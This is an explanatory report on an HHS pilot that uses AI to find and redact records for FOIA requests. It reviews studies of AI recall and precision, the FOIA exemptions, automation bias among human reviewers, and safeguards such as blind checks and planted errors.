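The best recent evidence comes from a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. Redgrave compared Relativity's AI tool, aiR, with an older machine-learning tool and a team of 24 reviewers on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Relevance was hard to judge because a document had to show compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard of federal rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances. An expert who had not seen either set of results then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

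Measured against the expert's judgments, aiR had 88% recall and 29% precision, while the older tool and its reviewers had 64% recall and 39% precision. In the sample, aiR found 64 of the 73 responsive documents and the older tool and its reviewers found 47, but aiR also marked as responsive about 160 documents that the expert considered irrelevant. Robert Keeling, who co-wrote the study, says in *Results Are In*, published on Relativity's website, that the AI review took about 18 hours of lawyers' time and the other review took 1,123.

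Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found the comparison unfair. The older tool's score counted only documents that the junior reviewers had also accepted, while aiR's score counted its selections without that check. When the check was applied to both tools, aiR's recall fell to 59.5%, slightly below the older tool's 64%. When it was applied to neither, the older tool's recall reached 97%, though it had put 34,409 of the 45,004 documents forward for review. A cheaper machine-learning method trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions did about as well as aiR. Cormack and Grossman developed that method, so they are not neutral either, but their objection to the original comparison is sound.

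The fall from 88% to 59.5% matters for HHS because it also has people check the system's suggestions. A reviewer who sees only the records the AI selected can remove irrelevant ones but can't restore those it discarded, and will sometimes remove relevant ones by mistake.

Some of the apparent mistakes are disagreements between reviewers. The junior reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert called responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of those the reviewers had accepted. Cormack and Grossman also report earlier studies in which two professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert read aiR's reasons for 151 documents he had rejected and changed ten of them to responsive. Nobody tested whether those changes were correct.

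The study covers one legal matter and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. Opioid lawsuits have also been so widely reported that the model's training data may have included an unusual amount about them. A request for emails about bacteria at one factory is probably easier to apply than a test of "reckless disregard", although an analyst would still have to decide whether an email about a leaking roof at the factory counts.

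Language models have had mixed results in picking out studies for literature reviews. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, found that people and GPT-5.4 each kept 82% to 83% of 316 eligible papers. They advise against letting a model exclude papers without supervision. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a better figure for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which wrongly excluded 2 of the 53 papers that a second person, working blind, would have included. With so few papers, the true rate of wrongful exclusion could be from about 0.5% to 13%.

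### Checking what the system discards

Suppose a search for a large request returns 50,000 documents, of which 2,000 are responsive. The system marks 2,400 as responsive and is right about 1,800 of them.

| | Marked responsive | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Not responsive | 600 | 47,400 | 48,000 |
| Total | 2,400 | 47,600 | 50,000 |

Recall is 1,800 ÷ 2,000, or 90%, and precision is 1,800 ÷ 2,400, or 75%. The system classifies 98.4% of all the documents correctly, but that figure means little, because a system that discarded everything would classify 96% correctly.

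The 200 missed documents are only 0.42% of the discarded pile, so an analyst who reads 1,000 discarded documents at random will find about four. Even at that low rate, the requester misses a tenth of the relevant records. If the analyst finds exactly four, the true number missed could plausibly be from about 50 to nearly 500, which puts recall between 79% and 97%. A larger sample would narrow the range.

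Such a check can also overstate how much of the responsive material was found. In the Redgrave study, the human team's routine check of the documents it had set aside indicated that the team had found 100% of the responsive material, when the true figure was 64%. Cameron explains that the check could not detect responsive documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected, and that those mistakes went back into the software as training examples. HHS would need to sample everything that will not reach the requester, whether a person or the system rejected it, and the person checking should not see the earlier decision.

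This check also does not cover records that the search did not retrieve. If the search had found only 90% of the responsive records in HHS's systems, about 222 more would be outside the 50,000, and the requester would receive at most 81% of all responsive records.

If a "not responsive" label counts as a suggestion that HHS analysts must approve, they have to look at all 47,600 discarded documents, and the system saves them little time at this stage. If it does not count, nobody sees the 200 responsive documents that the system missed. HHS could avoid both problems by having analysts read the 2,400 selected documents and a random sample of the rest, and by giving the requester the sample's results with the records.

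## How the system proposes redactions

After an analyst decides which records a request covers, the system reviews them and proposes what to withhold. The HHS pilot overview describes this step in a few sentences. The department's July privacy assessment (HHS, 2026) gives more detail about the Anata suite, which is probably the same system.

| Step | Pilot overview | Privacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
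| Extract the text | Accepts many record formats | Lists extracted text among its working copies |
| Give the AI its instructions | Uses agency guidance and the requirements of the case | Uses HHS guidance and the context of the document |
| Mark a passage | Yes | Yes |
| Assign an exemption | Implied | Yes |
| Write a reason | Yes, for every decision | Not mentioned |
| Apply the final redactions | Not described | Yes, after people finalise them |

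Neither document explains how the system carries out these steps, so the mechanics have to come from what is known of similar software.

### Getting the text out of the file

Text is easy to extract from an email or a Word document. A PDF usually stores characters and their positions on the page, so the software has to work out the reading order, and a table can come out as one jumbled line. A scan is a picture, so text-recognition software has to guess the letters. If it reads the first 9 of a Social Security number as a "g", a program looking for nine digits will miss the number. HHS does not mention scans. The software also has to record each word's position so it can place redactions on the original page.

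In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) describe having trouble extracting text from the 200 documents, mostly PDFs, that they collected to test redaction software. Text-recognition tools built on language models tidied the pages so much that they lost the original structure, so the researchers preferred the slightly mangled output of an ordinary extraction program. Ticked boxes also came out as different characters in different files. On a medical form, a lost tick beside "HIV positive" could change what an analyst should redact.

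The pilot has also processed spreadsheets in which some cells held a single value and others more than 1,100 words. A cell containing "41" could hold a patient's age, a dose or a price, so the software has to give the AI the column heading and probably the rest of the row.

### Giving the model its instructions

The software probably splits a long record into passages and sends each one to the language model with written instructions. These would include the exemptions, the relevant HHS guidance and facts about the case, such as the date the FDA sent the eye-drop factory a warning letter. The embeddings mentioned in the privacy assessment could help the software pick the guidance closest in meaning to each passage. However, splitting a record can remove context the model needs. If page 1 of a report names a patient and page 30 gives the diagnosis of "the complainant", a model that receives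 only page 30 cannot link the diagnosis to the patient.

The model then has to indicate exactly which words to remove. It can copy them out, and ordinary software can search for them in the record. The search fails if the model changes a comma, and the match is ambiguous if a name appears twice. Brynjólfsson and colleagues got better results when they asked the leading models to edit the document with a file-editing tool and converted the edits into redactions.

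Even a small model can learn to follow redaction rules written in ordinary language. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes training one, Phi 3.5, to do this. When the researchers asked a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to restore the removed words, it recovered less than a tenth of them, so the remaining text rarely revealed what Phi had removed. The test could not detect sensitive text that Phi had failed to remove.

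### Three methods on one email

Suppose that one of the 400 emails in the reporter's request reads as follows. All the details are invented.

> From: Helen Marsh, Director of Compliance
> To: David Okoro
> Date: 14 March 2025
>
> Maria Delgado (SSN 987-65-4321) has lost the sight in her left eye. She is the only pharmacist in Red Creek, Ohio. Inspectors found Pseudomonas on the filling line on 3 March. The company sterilises the bottles for 22 minutes at 118°C. I think we should send a warning letter before we ask for a recall. The night supervisor who rang us in confidence is afraid of losing his job.

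The oldest method uses fixed patterns. A pattern for Social Security numbers matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. This method is fast and predictable, but it checks only the format, so it would also mark a batch number written the same way.

A name recogniser is a small machine-learning model trained on sentences in which people have labelled the names, places and organisations. It learns to label each word from its spelling and the words around it, so it can find names that are not on any list. A large language model can also use one sentence to interpret another.

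The table shows what each method would typically do with the email.

| Text | Correct treatment | Fixed patterns | Name recogniser | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Marsh | Release | Leave | Mark | Leave, if told that senior officials' names are public |
| Maria Delgado | Withhold (6) | Leave | Mark | Mark |
| 987-65-4321 | Withhold (6) | Mark | Leave | Mark |
| The only pharmacist in Red Creek, Ohio | Withhold (6) | Leave | Mark the place only | Mark, if it sees that the job and town identify her |
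| Pseudomonas on the filling line | Release | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| 22 minutes at 118°C | Depends on the company (4) | Leave | Leave | Probably mark |
| I think we should send a warning letter... | Depends on the decision (5) | Leave | Leave | Probably mark |
| The night supervisor who rang us in confidence | Withhold (7) | Leave | Leave | Mark, if it recognises an informant |

Once the FDA redacts the name, the number and the sentence about the pharmacist, it could probably disclose that someone lost the sight in one eye, which the reporter would most want to know.

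*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two methods on 100 invented CVs containing 900 personal details. Fixed patterns, given each applicant's name in advance, caught 800 details and missed 100, all of them referees' names. Three designs that included a name recogniser caught all 900, but they needed a list of exceptions because the recogniser mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. The CVs all had the same layout and used only five referees' names, so the perfect scores don't show how well these designs would work on HHS records.

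Scores are much lower on harder documents. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), a paper on a specialised model for finding personal data, reports that the model found 72% of the details in legal texts and 68% in medical ones. The scoring counted only exact matches, so the model may have partly identified some of the details counted as missed.

Anonymisation tools are particularly weak at handling indirect clues such as "the only pharmacist in Red Creek". *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tools on texts about invented people whose characteristics followed US census data, then used a language model to try to identify the people from the anonymised texts. A person counted as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other details to narrow the field to fewer than five people in the country. The risk of identification was 44% when the original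 texts gave the details in standard form and 69% when they gave them in unusual forms. Tools based on large language models generally handled the unusual forms better than name recognisers did, but most tools of either kind did little about details that the text only implied.

People have trouble with such indirect clues too. *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026) compares manual anonymization with two small language models in two case studies. People misclassified about 1% of direct identifiers, fewer than either model, but 13% to 14% of the weakest indirect identifiers, on which both models did better.

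Combining the methods makes sense. In the CV test, the slowest name recogniser would have added only 0.4% to the time of a typical call to a large language model. *Transforming Sensitive Documents into Quantitative Data* (2025) describes using all three methods together to produce anonymous summaries of court decisions. The researchers read 542 of the summaries, a twentieth of the total, and found no identifying details. About one in 200 summaries could still contain such details, or some 50 in the whole collection. HHS says the Anata suite does not rely "solely" on keywords or fixed patterns, which suggests it may use them alongside the language model.

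### Personal privacy: Exemption 6

Baron and Wilczek note that agencies have long been able to buy software that finds numbers such as passport and telephone numbers. Other exempt material is harder to find because whether it is exempt often depends on facts outside the text.

Under Exemption 6, the analyst must weigh privacy against the public interest only if release would intrude on someone's privacy more than trivially. The requester's private reasons for asking do not count. The analyst can withhold the information only if the intrusion would be "clearly unwarranted", so the law favours release in close cases.

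Federal rules make the names, job titles and salaries of most government employees public. Removing Helen Marsh's name would hide who wanted to send the warning letter. But if her email had mentioned that she was having cancer treatment, the analyst should normally withhold that sentence and leave her name at the top. The model may also need facts that are not on the page, such as whether a person has agreed to the release of their information or has died, since death weakens the privacy claim.

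Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to redact parts of their test documents. The participants removed 89.4% of the items that the researchers considered private in any setting, but only 47.7% of those whose privacy depended on context. Some participants removed nearly all of the context-dependent items, and others removed hardly any. Without a rule for these items, people disagree about what to redact, so a model cannot match everyone's choices.

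The researchers also tested 35 models with a score that rewards covering clearly private items and penalises wrong redactions. The leading language models averaged 0.71 out of 1, and the best small recognisers 0.58. On the documents that people had also redacted, the leading models did better than people, scoring 0.81 against 0.77 for the people's majority choices. However, the scoring generally gave no credit for redacting items that depended on context, so it is weak evidence of how well the models make the judgements that Exemption 6 requires.

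### Commercial information: Exemption 4

In *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had required proof that release would cause a business substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement, made confidentiality depend on whether the business keeps the information private, and allowed the department to withhold the figures. It left open whether information can be confidential if the government has not promised to keep it private.

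A language model can recognise that "22 minutes at 118°C" describes part of a manufacturing process, but the email doesn't show whether the eye-drop company keeps the figure secret or has published it in a patent, or whether the FDA promised to keep it private. HHS could add the company's objections to the case instructions, or connect the system to patents and public filings, but it has not said that it does either.

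A "confidential" stamp is weak evidence that a page is confidential, because a company can stamp every page it submits. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) reports that programs trained to spot sensitive documents can score very well when the text still contains secrecy markings, then fail once somebody removes them. A redaction model that relied on stamps would withhold any stamped page, even a brochure, and would release a formula if it had no stamp.

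MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, took a simpler approach in a prototype it was offering to agencies for free by May 2023. According to MITRE's *Freedom of Information Act Assistant*, the tool looks for "money figures" under Exemption 4, deliberative text under Exemption 5 and personal information under Exemption 6. Analysts accept or reject its suggestions. MITRE says these exemptions account for more than 37% of FOIA redactions. Looking for sums of money finds only part of what Exemption 4 covers, however. The tool would find nothing commercial in Marsh's email, and it might flag a contract price that the government had already published.

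*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested how well language models redact texts under written confidentiality rules, which is closer to what HHS describes. It used 514 texts, including 342 emails from the energy company Enron and 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. It listed 8,053 facts that a reader could learn or infer from the texts, and marked which ones the rules protected. When the models masked sensitive words and phrases, they hid 36% to 52% of the protected facts and preserved 73% to 85% of the others. Rewriting the text hid more of the protected facts. The best result hid 80.9% of them but preserved only 37.6% of the others.

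FOIA staff cannot rewrite records, because the requester is entitled to the original with the exempt parts removed. The test masked text by matching keywords, and a system that can remove whole clauses should do better. Even so, the low scores show how often a reader can work out a missing fact from the words around it.

### Internal deliberation: Exemption 5

Whether the deliberative process privilege covers Marsh's remark of 14 March depends partly on when the FDA decided to send the warning letter. The remark probably qualifies if the FDA decided on 2 April, but probably does not if it had already decided on 10 March.

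The writer's role also matters. A junior official's recommendation to a superior is usually deliberative, whereas a superior's explanation of a decision to staff usually is not. If Marsh has the final say on warning letters, "I think we should" may be a polite order. The privilege can also lapse if the agency later adopts a recommendation as its official reasoning, and sharing the email with someone outside the government would normally defeat it. Software can check the recipients' addresses fairly easily, but someone has to supply information about the decision and who made it.

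In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), Baron, Sayed and Oard wrote that they knew of no earlier attempt to apply machine learning to a US FOIA exemption. Their first difficulty was finding examples, because the text that agencies withhold is not public. They used papers from the Clinton White House for which the legal limits on releasing advice to the president had expired. Most came from the files of Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, and the rest from those of her colleague Cynthia Rice.

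A lawyer labelled about 2,700 paragraphs as privileged or not, and a second lawyer independently labelled 447 of them. They disagreed on 75, many of which were talking points for officials' public appearances, a category on which courts have also disagreed. The two lawyers then discussed the 75 paragraphs and agreed on a label for each.

The researchers then trained several simple programs and scored them by F1, a measure that combines recall and precision and is high only when both are high. The best programs scored 70% to 83% when trained and tested on the same person's files, with labels from the same reviewer. The best score was 57% when programs were trained on Kagan's files and tested on Rice's, and 54% the other way around. Marking every paragraph as privileged would have scored 39% and 49%.

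One likely cause is that the programs had partly learned the subjects of the files. In one program, "vouchers" and "accreditation" were among the words that counted most towards privilege. A search for words such as "recommendation" and "option" did even worse, finding only 32% of the privileged paragraphs in Kagan's files. The study also made the task easier than real FOIA work by treating every document as a draft and ignoring whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm.

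MITRE built on this work. MITRE's *Searching for Solutions* explains that its tool finds deliberative language with BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model. MITRE trained BERT on examples labelled with the help of a University of Maryland FOIA expert. A separate name recogniser finds personal information.

Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, tested two newer models on 4,502 sentences from the same White House papers. Experts had labelled 1,291 of the sentences as deliberative. The models were Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an agency's own computer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model.

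| Model and method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's BERT model | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen, asked a plain question | 46% | 71% |
| Qwen, with reasoning steps and difficult examples | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen, with further copies of the model checking the answer | 40% | 77% |
| Gemini, asked a plain question | 81% | 55% |

The instructions made a large difference to Qwen's performance. It did best with instructions to consider whether a decision was still open and whether the sentence expressed an opinion, along with five examples of sentences it had previously got wrong. Having the model check its own work made it too cautious, and it missed more than half of the deliberative sentences.

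At 80% recall and 54% precision, Qwen would find about 1,030 of the 1,291 deliberative sentences, miss 260 and wrongly mark 870 others. Larooij and Graus consider recall more important because failing to redact something sensitive can do more harm than suggesting too many redactions. This is a good argument for redacting a patient's name, but a weaker one for redacting internal advice, which an agency is usually free to release and must release unless it foresees harm.

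Today's leading models are much stronger than either of these and would probably make fewer mistakes. They would still need the date of the decision and the writer's role. The experts labelled each sentence without considering the rest of the document, so the test does not show how well any model would use those facts.

### Whether the written reason shows how the model decided

Suppose the system marks Marsh's remark and gives the reason "Recommendation made before the FDA decided whether to send a warning letter". That reason could be a correct legal argument even if something else led the model to mark the sentence.

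A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, so its stated reason can influence a redaction only if the software asks for the reason first. In Larooij and Graus's test, asking Qwen to write out its reasoning before it answered raised recall from 46% to 75% and lowered precision from 71% to 54%. The reasoning therefore affected the answers, but it may still have left out something else that affected them.

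The wording of a sentence could be one such influence. Larooij and Graus found that, among the sentences Qwen classified correctly under every method, 85% of the deliberative ones contained a first-person word such as "I" or "we", compared with 35% of the others. This does not prove that the model relied on those words, because people tend to give opinions in the first person. But a model could label a sentence deliberative because of the words "I think" and still give a reason about the date of the decision.

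HHS could test this by changing one detail at a time. If staff changed the case instructions to say that the FDA had sent the letter on 10 March, a model that relied on timing should stop marking the remark. They could also replace "I think we should send" with "My advice is to send", which should make no difference. HHS has not said whether it has run such tests.

Larooij and Graus warn that language models' explanations can be plausible without being correct. Baron and Wilczek are more hopeful, and expect that language models could explain withholdings to requesters at least as well as agencies do now. A reason can be useful without revealing how the model decided, if it contains something an analyst can check. An analyst can easily compare "The FDA decided on 2 April" with the file, but learns almost nothing from "release would harm internal discussion."

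### Removing the text from the released file

HHS says the Anata suite applies redactions after authorised users have finalised them, and lists redacted output files among the records it keeps. It does not say whether the software deletes the text or only covers it.

A black rectangle in a PDF can cover text without removing it from the file, so a reader can copy the hidden words and paste them elsewhere. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with redactions that failed in this way.

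Proper redaction software deletes the characters themselves. With a scan, it has to black out the part of the picture that shows them and delete the invisible text that text-recognition software often stores behind it. Comments, earlier versions, hidden spreadsheet columns and file names can contain the same information. A file called "Delgado_complaint.pdf" would still reveal Maria Delgado's surname to the reporter, even if her name had been deleted from every page.

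Spreadsheets need extra care because readers can use the visible numbers to calculate a redacted one. If a column shows 12, 9, a redacted cell and 20, with a total of 58, the missing number is 17. The analyst would have to withhold the total or another figure as well.

Software can catch many of these failures by extracting all the text from the finished file, including its hidden parts, and searching it for each name and number the analyst removed. Some matches will be harmless, since a name may be exempt in one place and public in another, but a Social Security number that turns up almost certainly means the redaction failed.

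## What the human reviewers do

In the HHS pilot, the AI does the first-level review and marks the passages it proposes to withhold. Analysts do the second-level review, and HHS says the time saved lets them make "nuanced judgement calls". In the invented email about the eye-drop factory, the AI would mark Maria Delgado's Social Security number, and the analyst could concentrate on whether Exemption 5 covers Helen Marsh's advice to send a warning letter.

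In the manual process, one analyst usually marks a record and a more experienced one checks it, so two people have a chance to notice a patient's name. If the AI replaces the first analyst, only one person has that chance.

In its July privacy assessment of the Anata suite, HHS says that "cleared legal reviewers" accept, edit or add redactions. Some of these reviewers seem to be contractors, because HHS also mentions extra training for Anata's contractors on their "review responsibilities". HHS staff then make the final decision on release. A record could therefore be marked by the AI, corrected by a contractor and approved by an HHS analyst.

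HHS stated that records "submitted for HHS review" had an error rate below 5%. If contractors had already corrected those records, the figure measures the AI and the contractors together, and the AI alone may have made many more mistakes. Anata's staff would also be checking their own company's product, so HHS employees should do any accuracy tests.

### Whether analysts read every page

HHS says in the pilot overview that analysts review and approve all of the system's suggestions. But it reports that, in a test on 13,089 pages, the system left no name, personal address or identifying number visible in "the pages manually reviewed", which suggests that nobody manually reviewed the others.

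The most likely explanation is that the test measured speed and HHS was not preparing to release the pages. In that case, analysts would have read some of the pages to check the system's accuracy, and would review all of them before a real release. The timing supports this, because the system made 148,813 redactions in 8 hours and 4 minutes, about five a second, which is too fast for analysts to have approved each one as it worked.

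Analysts may instead look at every suggestion without reading every page. By jumping from one marked passage to the next, they could skip most of the text. HHS says in the privacy assessment that reviewers "must evaluate the full content of assigned records", which counts against this possibility. However, HHS wrote this to explain why reviewers need access to personal information, and it does not say that it assigns every record to a reviewer.

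"Reviewed and approved" could also cover bulk approval, where an analyst looks at a few pages and accepts the rest with one click. In its May report, HHS promised that qualified FOIA professionals would test and review "all AI outputs", but did not say how closely they would do so.

To settle the question, HHS would have to disclose whether it released the 13,089 pages, how many of them people read, and how it chose which ones they read. It would also have to say whether analysts must open every page before a release, including pages with no markings. If the pilot system is the Anata suite, HHS should be able to answer much of this from its logs, which record who opens a document and who changes a redaction.

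In an article summarised by the Brechner Freedom of Information Project (*Study: Government AI in FOIA requires transparency measures*), Ronald Capaldi argues that agencies should have to explain publicly how they use AI on records requests. Capaldi also calls for clarifying FOIA's trade secret exemption so that agencies cannot use it to hide contractors' procedures.

### How long full review takes

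HHS has not published how long its analysts spend on a page. The table uses assumed times of five seconds to check a redaction and one minute to read a page.

| Task | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own work | Reported by HHS | 8 hours |
| Checking every redaction | 148,813 × 5 seconds | 207 hours |
| Reading every page | 13,089 × 1 minute | 218 hours |
| Doing both separately | 207 + 218 | 425 hours |

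The pages had about 11 redactions each, so checking them at five seconds apiece takes nearly a minute per page. An analyst who allows a minute a page has almost no time left to read the unmarked text. Checking the redactions and reading the rest properly would take one person nearly 11 working weeks. Five seconds is enough to check a redacted Social Security number, but deciding whether a company keeps a sterilisation temperature secret takes far longer.

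Human review therefore largely determines how long the job takes. If the analysts spend only a minute reading each page, the whole job takes 226 hours, and doubling the system's speed would save four hours. Ten analysts could finish the reading in about three days, but HHS would still have to pay for 218 hours of work.

The pilot could still save a lot of labour, because staff would no longer have to mark the pages from scratch, which probably takes longer than checking them. HHS gives no figure for this. It says only that manual review would have taken "voluminous reviewer-days". But the total time cannot fall to the "single day" that HHS mentions unless people skip most of the review.

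An office with a large backlog will be tempted to check only the marked passages. This can correct over-redaction but cannot find missed redactions. Suppose a set of records contains 1,000 exempt passages, and the system marks 950 of them along with 100 passages that the agency should release. An analyst who checks every marking perfectly will remove the 100 mistakes, raising precision from about 90% to 100%. Recall stays at 95%, and the requester receives the 50 missed passages, which could include the sentence that identifies Delgado as the only pharmacist in Red Creek.

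Reading everything does catch such mistakes. *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes* describes how two eye doctors read all 480 notes after software had removed patients' details. They found ten identifying details that the software had missed: seven clinic names, two mistyped dates and an address. The software had also removed an average of about six harmless words per note, which the doctors did not restore. This was reasonable for a research dataset, but FOIA staff would have to restore them.

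### Whether people catch the AI's mistakes

Even an analyst who reads every page may trust the AI too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In fields such as aviation, this bias has led people to overlook problems a system did not flag and to follow its bad advice. A FOIA analyst could similarly leave a patient's name visible because the AI had not marked it, or approve a redaction the law does not allow.

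In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check suggestions they believe come from an AI. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes language models make. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

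Participants judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. How often they caught a mistake depended heavily on its type:

| Mistake | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the written rules for what counts | 31% |

People who liked AI missed more mistakes than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, although it was only 75 pence. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones.

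The 31% figure is worrying for HHS because its analysts are supposed to be most useful where a redaction depends on legal rules. Most of them should do better than the online workers in the experiment, who had just read a short tutorial. The experiment also had no group working without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes came from trusting the AI rather than from the difficulty of the task.

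*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging experiment that did have such a group. Sixty-six law students reviewed debt collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. They had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether the files, which averaged about 55 pages, met seven legal requirements. Some students, chosen at random, received recommendations from a system built on GPT-4.1, with quotations from the files.

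The students with AI help judged the requirements 6.0% more accurately and 25.9% faster than the unaided students. They accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but caught most of the AI's mistakes. They were also more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements. Accuracy improved most on questions where students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment.

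Redaction is similar in one way, since checking a marked name is quicker than finding an unmarked one. But the students had to answer a question about every requirement, whether or not the AI had found a problem. Analysts don't have to answer anything about a page with no markings. HHS could imitate the experiment by making analysts confirm, for each record, that they have looked for patients, informants and trade secrets in the unmarked text.

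The form of the AI's reasons may also matter. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, and giving them evidence they could check reduced this effect. This is a good argument for having the HHS system quote the file in its reasons, so that an analyst can check, for example, when the FDA decided to send the warning letter.

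Automation bias is probably weaker among experts doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had experts do realistic tasks from their own fields. Three of the nine did the same, and found much weaker evidence of the bias than the other six. HHS analysts know FOIA and are responsible for the result, so they may be more careful than online workers, but their large backlog gives them a reason to hurry.

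### Mistakes in manual review

HHS could fairly reply that tired people reading thousands of pages also make mistakes. Worledge and colleagues found such mistakes in Los Angeles, where court staff spend an average of four minutes checking each debt case against more than a dozen requirements. The court granted all 92 requests for judgment in a random sample, though six had defects serious enough to warrant rejection.

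Participants in the redaction study by Brynjólfsson and colleagues missed about a tenth of the clearly private items, even though they worked on only about 25 lines at a time. They also redacted about 6% of the stretches of text that should have stayed visible. Larooij and Graus cite earlier research in which suggestions from a simpler machine-learning program made people reviewing sensitive documents substantially faster and more accurate.

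The useful comparison is between an analyst working with the AI and the two analysts who would otherwise review the record. HHS could give both teams the same few hundred pages, then have an expert count the mistakes in each version without knowing which team produced it. HHS has not published such a test. In 2020, Baron and colleagues argued that the key question about their own software was how much it would help real FOIA reviewers.

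### Safeguards

HHS has not said whether it uses blind checks, planted errors or confidence scores, or tracks how often analysts overrule the AI. All four would take less work than reading every page twice.

In a blind check, a second analyst redacts a random selection of pages without seeing what the AI or the first analyst marked. Comparing the two versions shows both missed redactions and over-redactions. The selection has to include unmarked pages, because a name is easiest to miss there. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* describes a similar check, though not a blind one, on Japanese medical records. Two auditors read 400 records after software had processed them and found no remaining names, addresses or other direct identifiers. The researchers warned that records outside the sample could still contain some.

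One HHS analyst would need about seven hours to read 400 pages. If a blind check of 400 random pages found no mistakes, up to about 100 of the 13,089 pages could still plausibly contain one. That result would be useful to have before a release, but it would not prove that the release is safe.

Staff could test the analysts by planting errors, removing some correct redactions and adding some wrong ones, then counting how many the analysts fix. Suppose the analysts fix 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, and correct 120 of the AI's own mistakes. If the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones, the AI made about 150 mistakes and about 30 remain. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that planting only mistyped numbers would make the analysts look better at catching mistakes than they are. The software must undo every planted error before release, or the test could expose a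 patient's name.

HHS could also have analysts start with the passages that the model is least certain about, while the analysts are fresh. *GAZE* (2025) describes a similar system for reviewing video, which gives people a queue of items in order of priority, each with a confidence score. For redaction, the model should also score the passages it leaves unmarked. If it gives a sentence a 45% chance of being exempt, an analyst should read that sentence carefully. But the scores are useful only if they are accurate, and they will not reveal mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. If the model does not detect that "the only pharmacist in Red Creek" identifies someone, it will give the sentence a low chance of being exempt, so analysts still have to read some pages at random.

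HHS could easily track how often analysts overrule the AI if the pilot uses the Anata suite, which already logs its recommendations and what reviewers do with them. HHS should count added, removed and changed redactions separately for each exemption. A single overall rate could hide a serious problem, because analysts might rightly accept nearly every redaction of a Social Security number while also accepting poorly justified redactions of internal advice.

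A low rate of changes can mean that the AI is accurate or that analysts are not checking. In *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models detect private information, people changed 348 of 14,451 majority verdicts by a group of models, or 2.4%. They recorded their own judgments before seeing the models' answers, which makes the low rate better evidence of real agreement. HHS could learn more from its own rate by comparing it with the results of blind checks and planted errors, and by looking at how long analysts spend on each page.

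How often reviewers reject a suggestion also depends on how much work it takes to reject it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer than the other half did. Their accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But if HHS lets analysts accept a redaction with one click and makes them write a paragraph to remove it, more unnecessary redactions will probably stay in. Analysts should be able to accept or remove a redaction with one click, and HHS could ask for written reasons on a random sample of both decisions.

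## What the speed and accuracy figures show

HHS has published results from four tests of the pilot system. For each test, it gives the size of the job and the time taken. The last column shows the rates calculated from these figures.

| Test | Material | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First document test | 13,089 pages in 1,102 documents | 8 h 4 min | About 1,620 pages an hour |
| Second document test | 44,811 pages in 13,456 documents | 19 h 16 min | About 2,326 pages an hour |
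| Smaller spreadsheet | 17,457 cells | 2 min 29 s | 117 cells a second |
| Larger spreadsheet | 231,457 cells | "A few days" | About 0.9 cells a second over three full days |

HHS reports the number of redactions only for the first test, in which the system made 148,813, or 11.4 a page. That is also the only test with an accuracy result. Reviewers found no missed names, personal addresses or identifying numbers in the pages they checked. HHS says the system worked "with maximum accuracy around the clock" in the second test, but gives no accuracy figure for that test. It also reports an error rate below 5%, but does not link it to any of the four tests.

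### Speed

The document-processing speeds are believable. The system took about two seconds a page, which is ordinary for software that sends many pages to a language model at once. The speed depends largely on how much computing power HHS pays for. If the 400 emails in the reporter's request came to 1,000 pages, the system would need 37 minutes at the slower rate and 26 at the faster one, a small difference when analysts need days to check the result.

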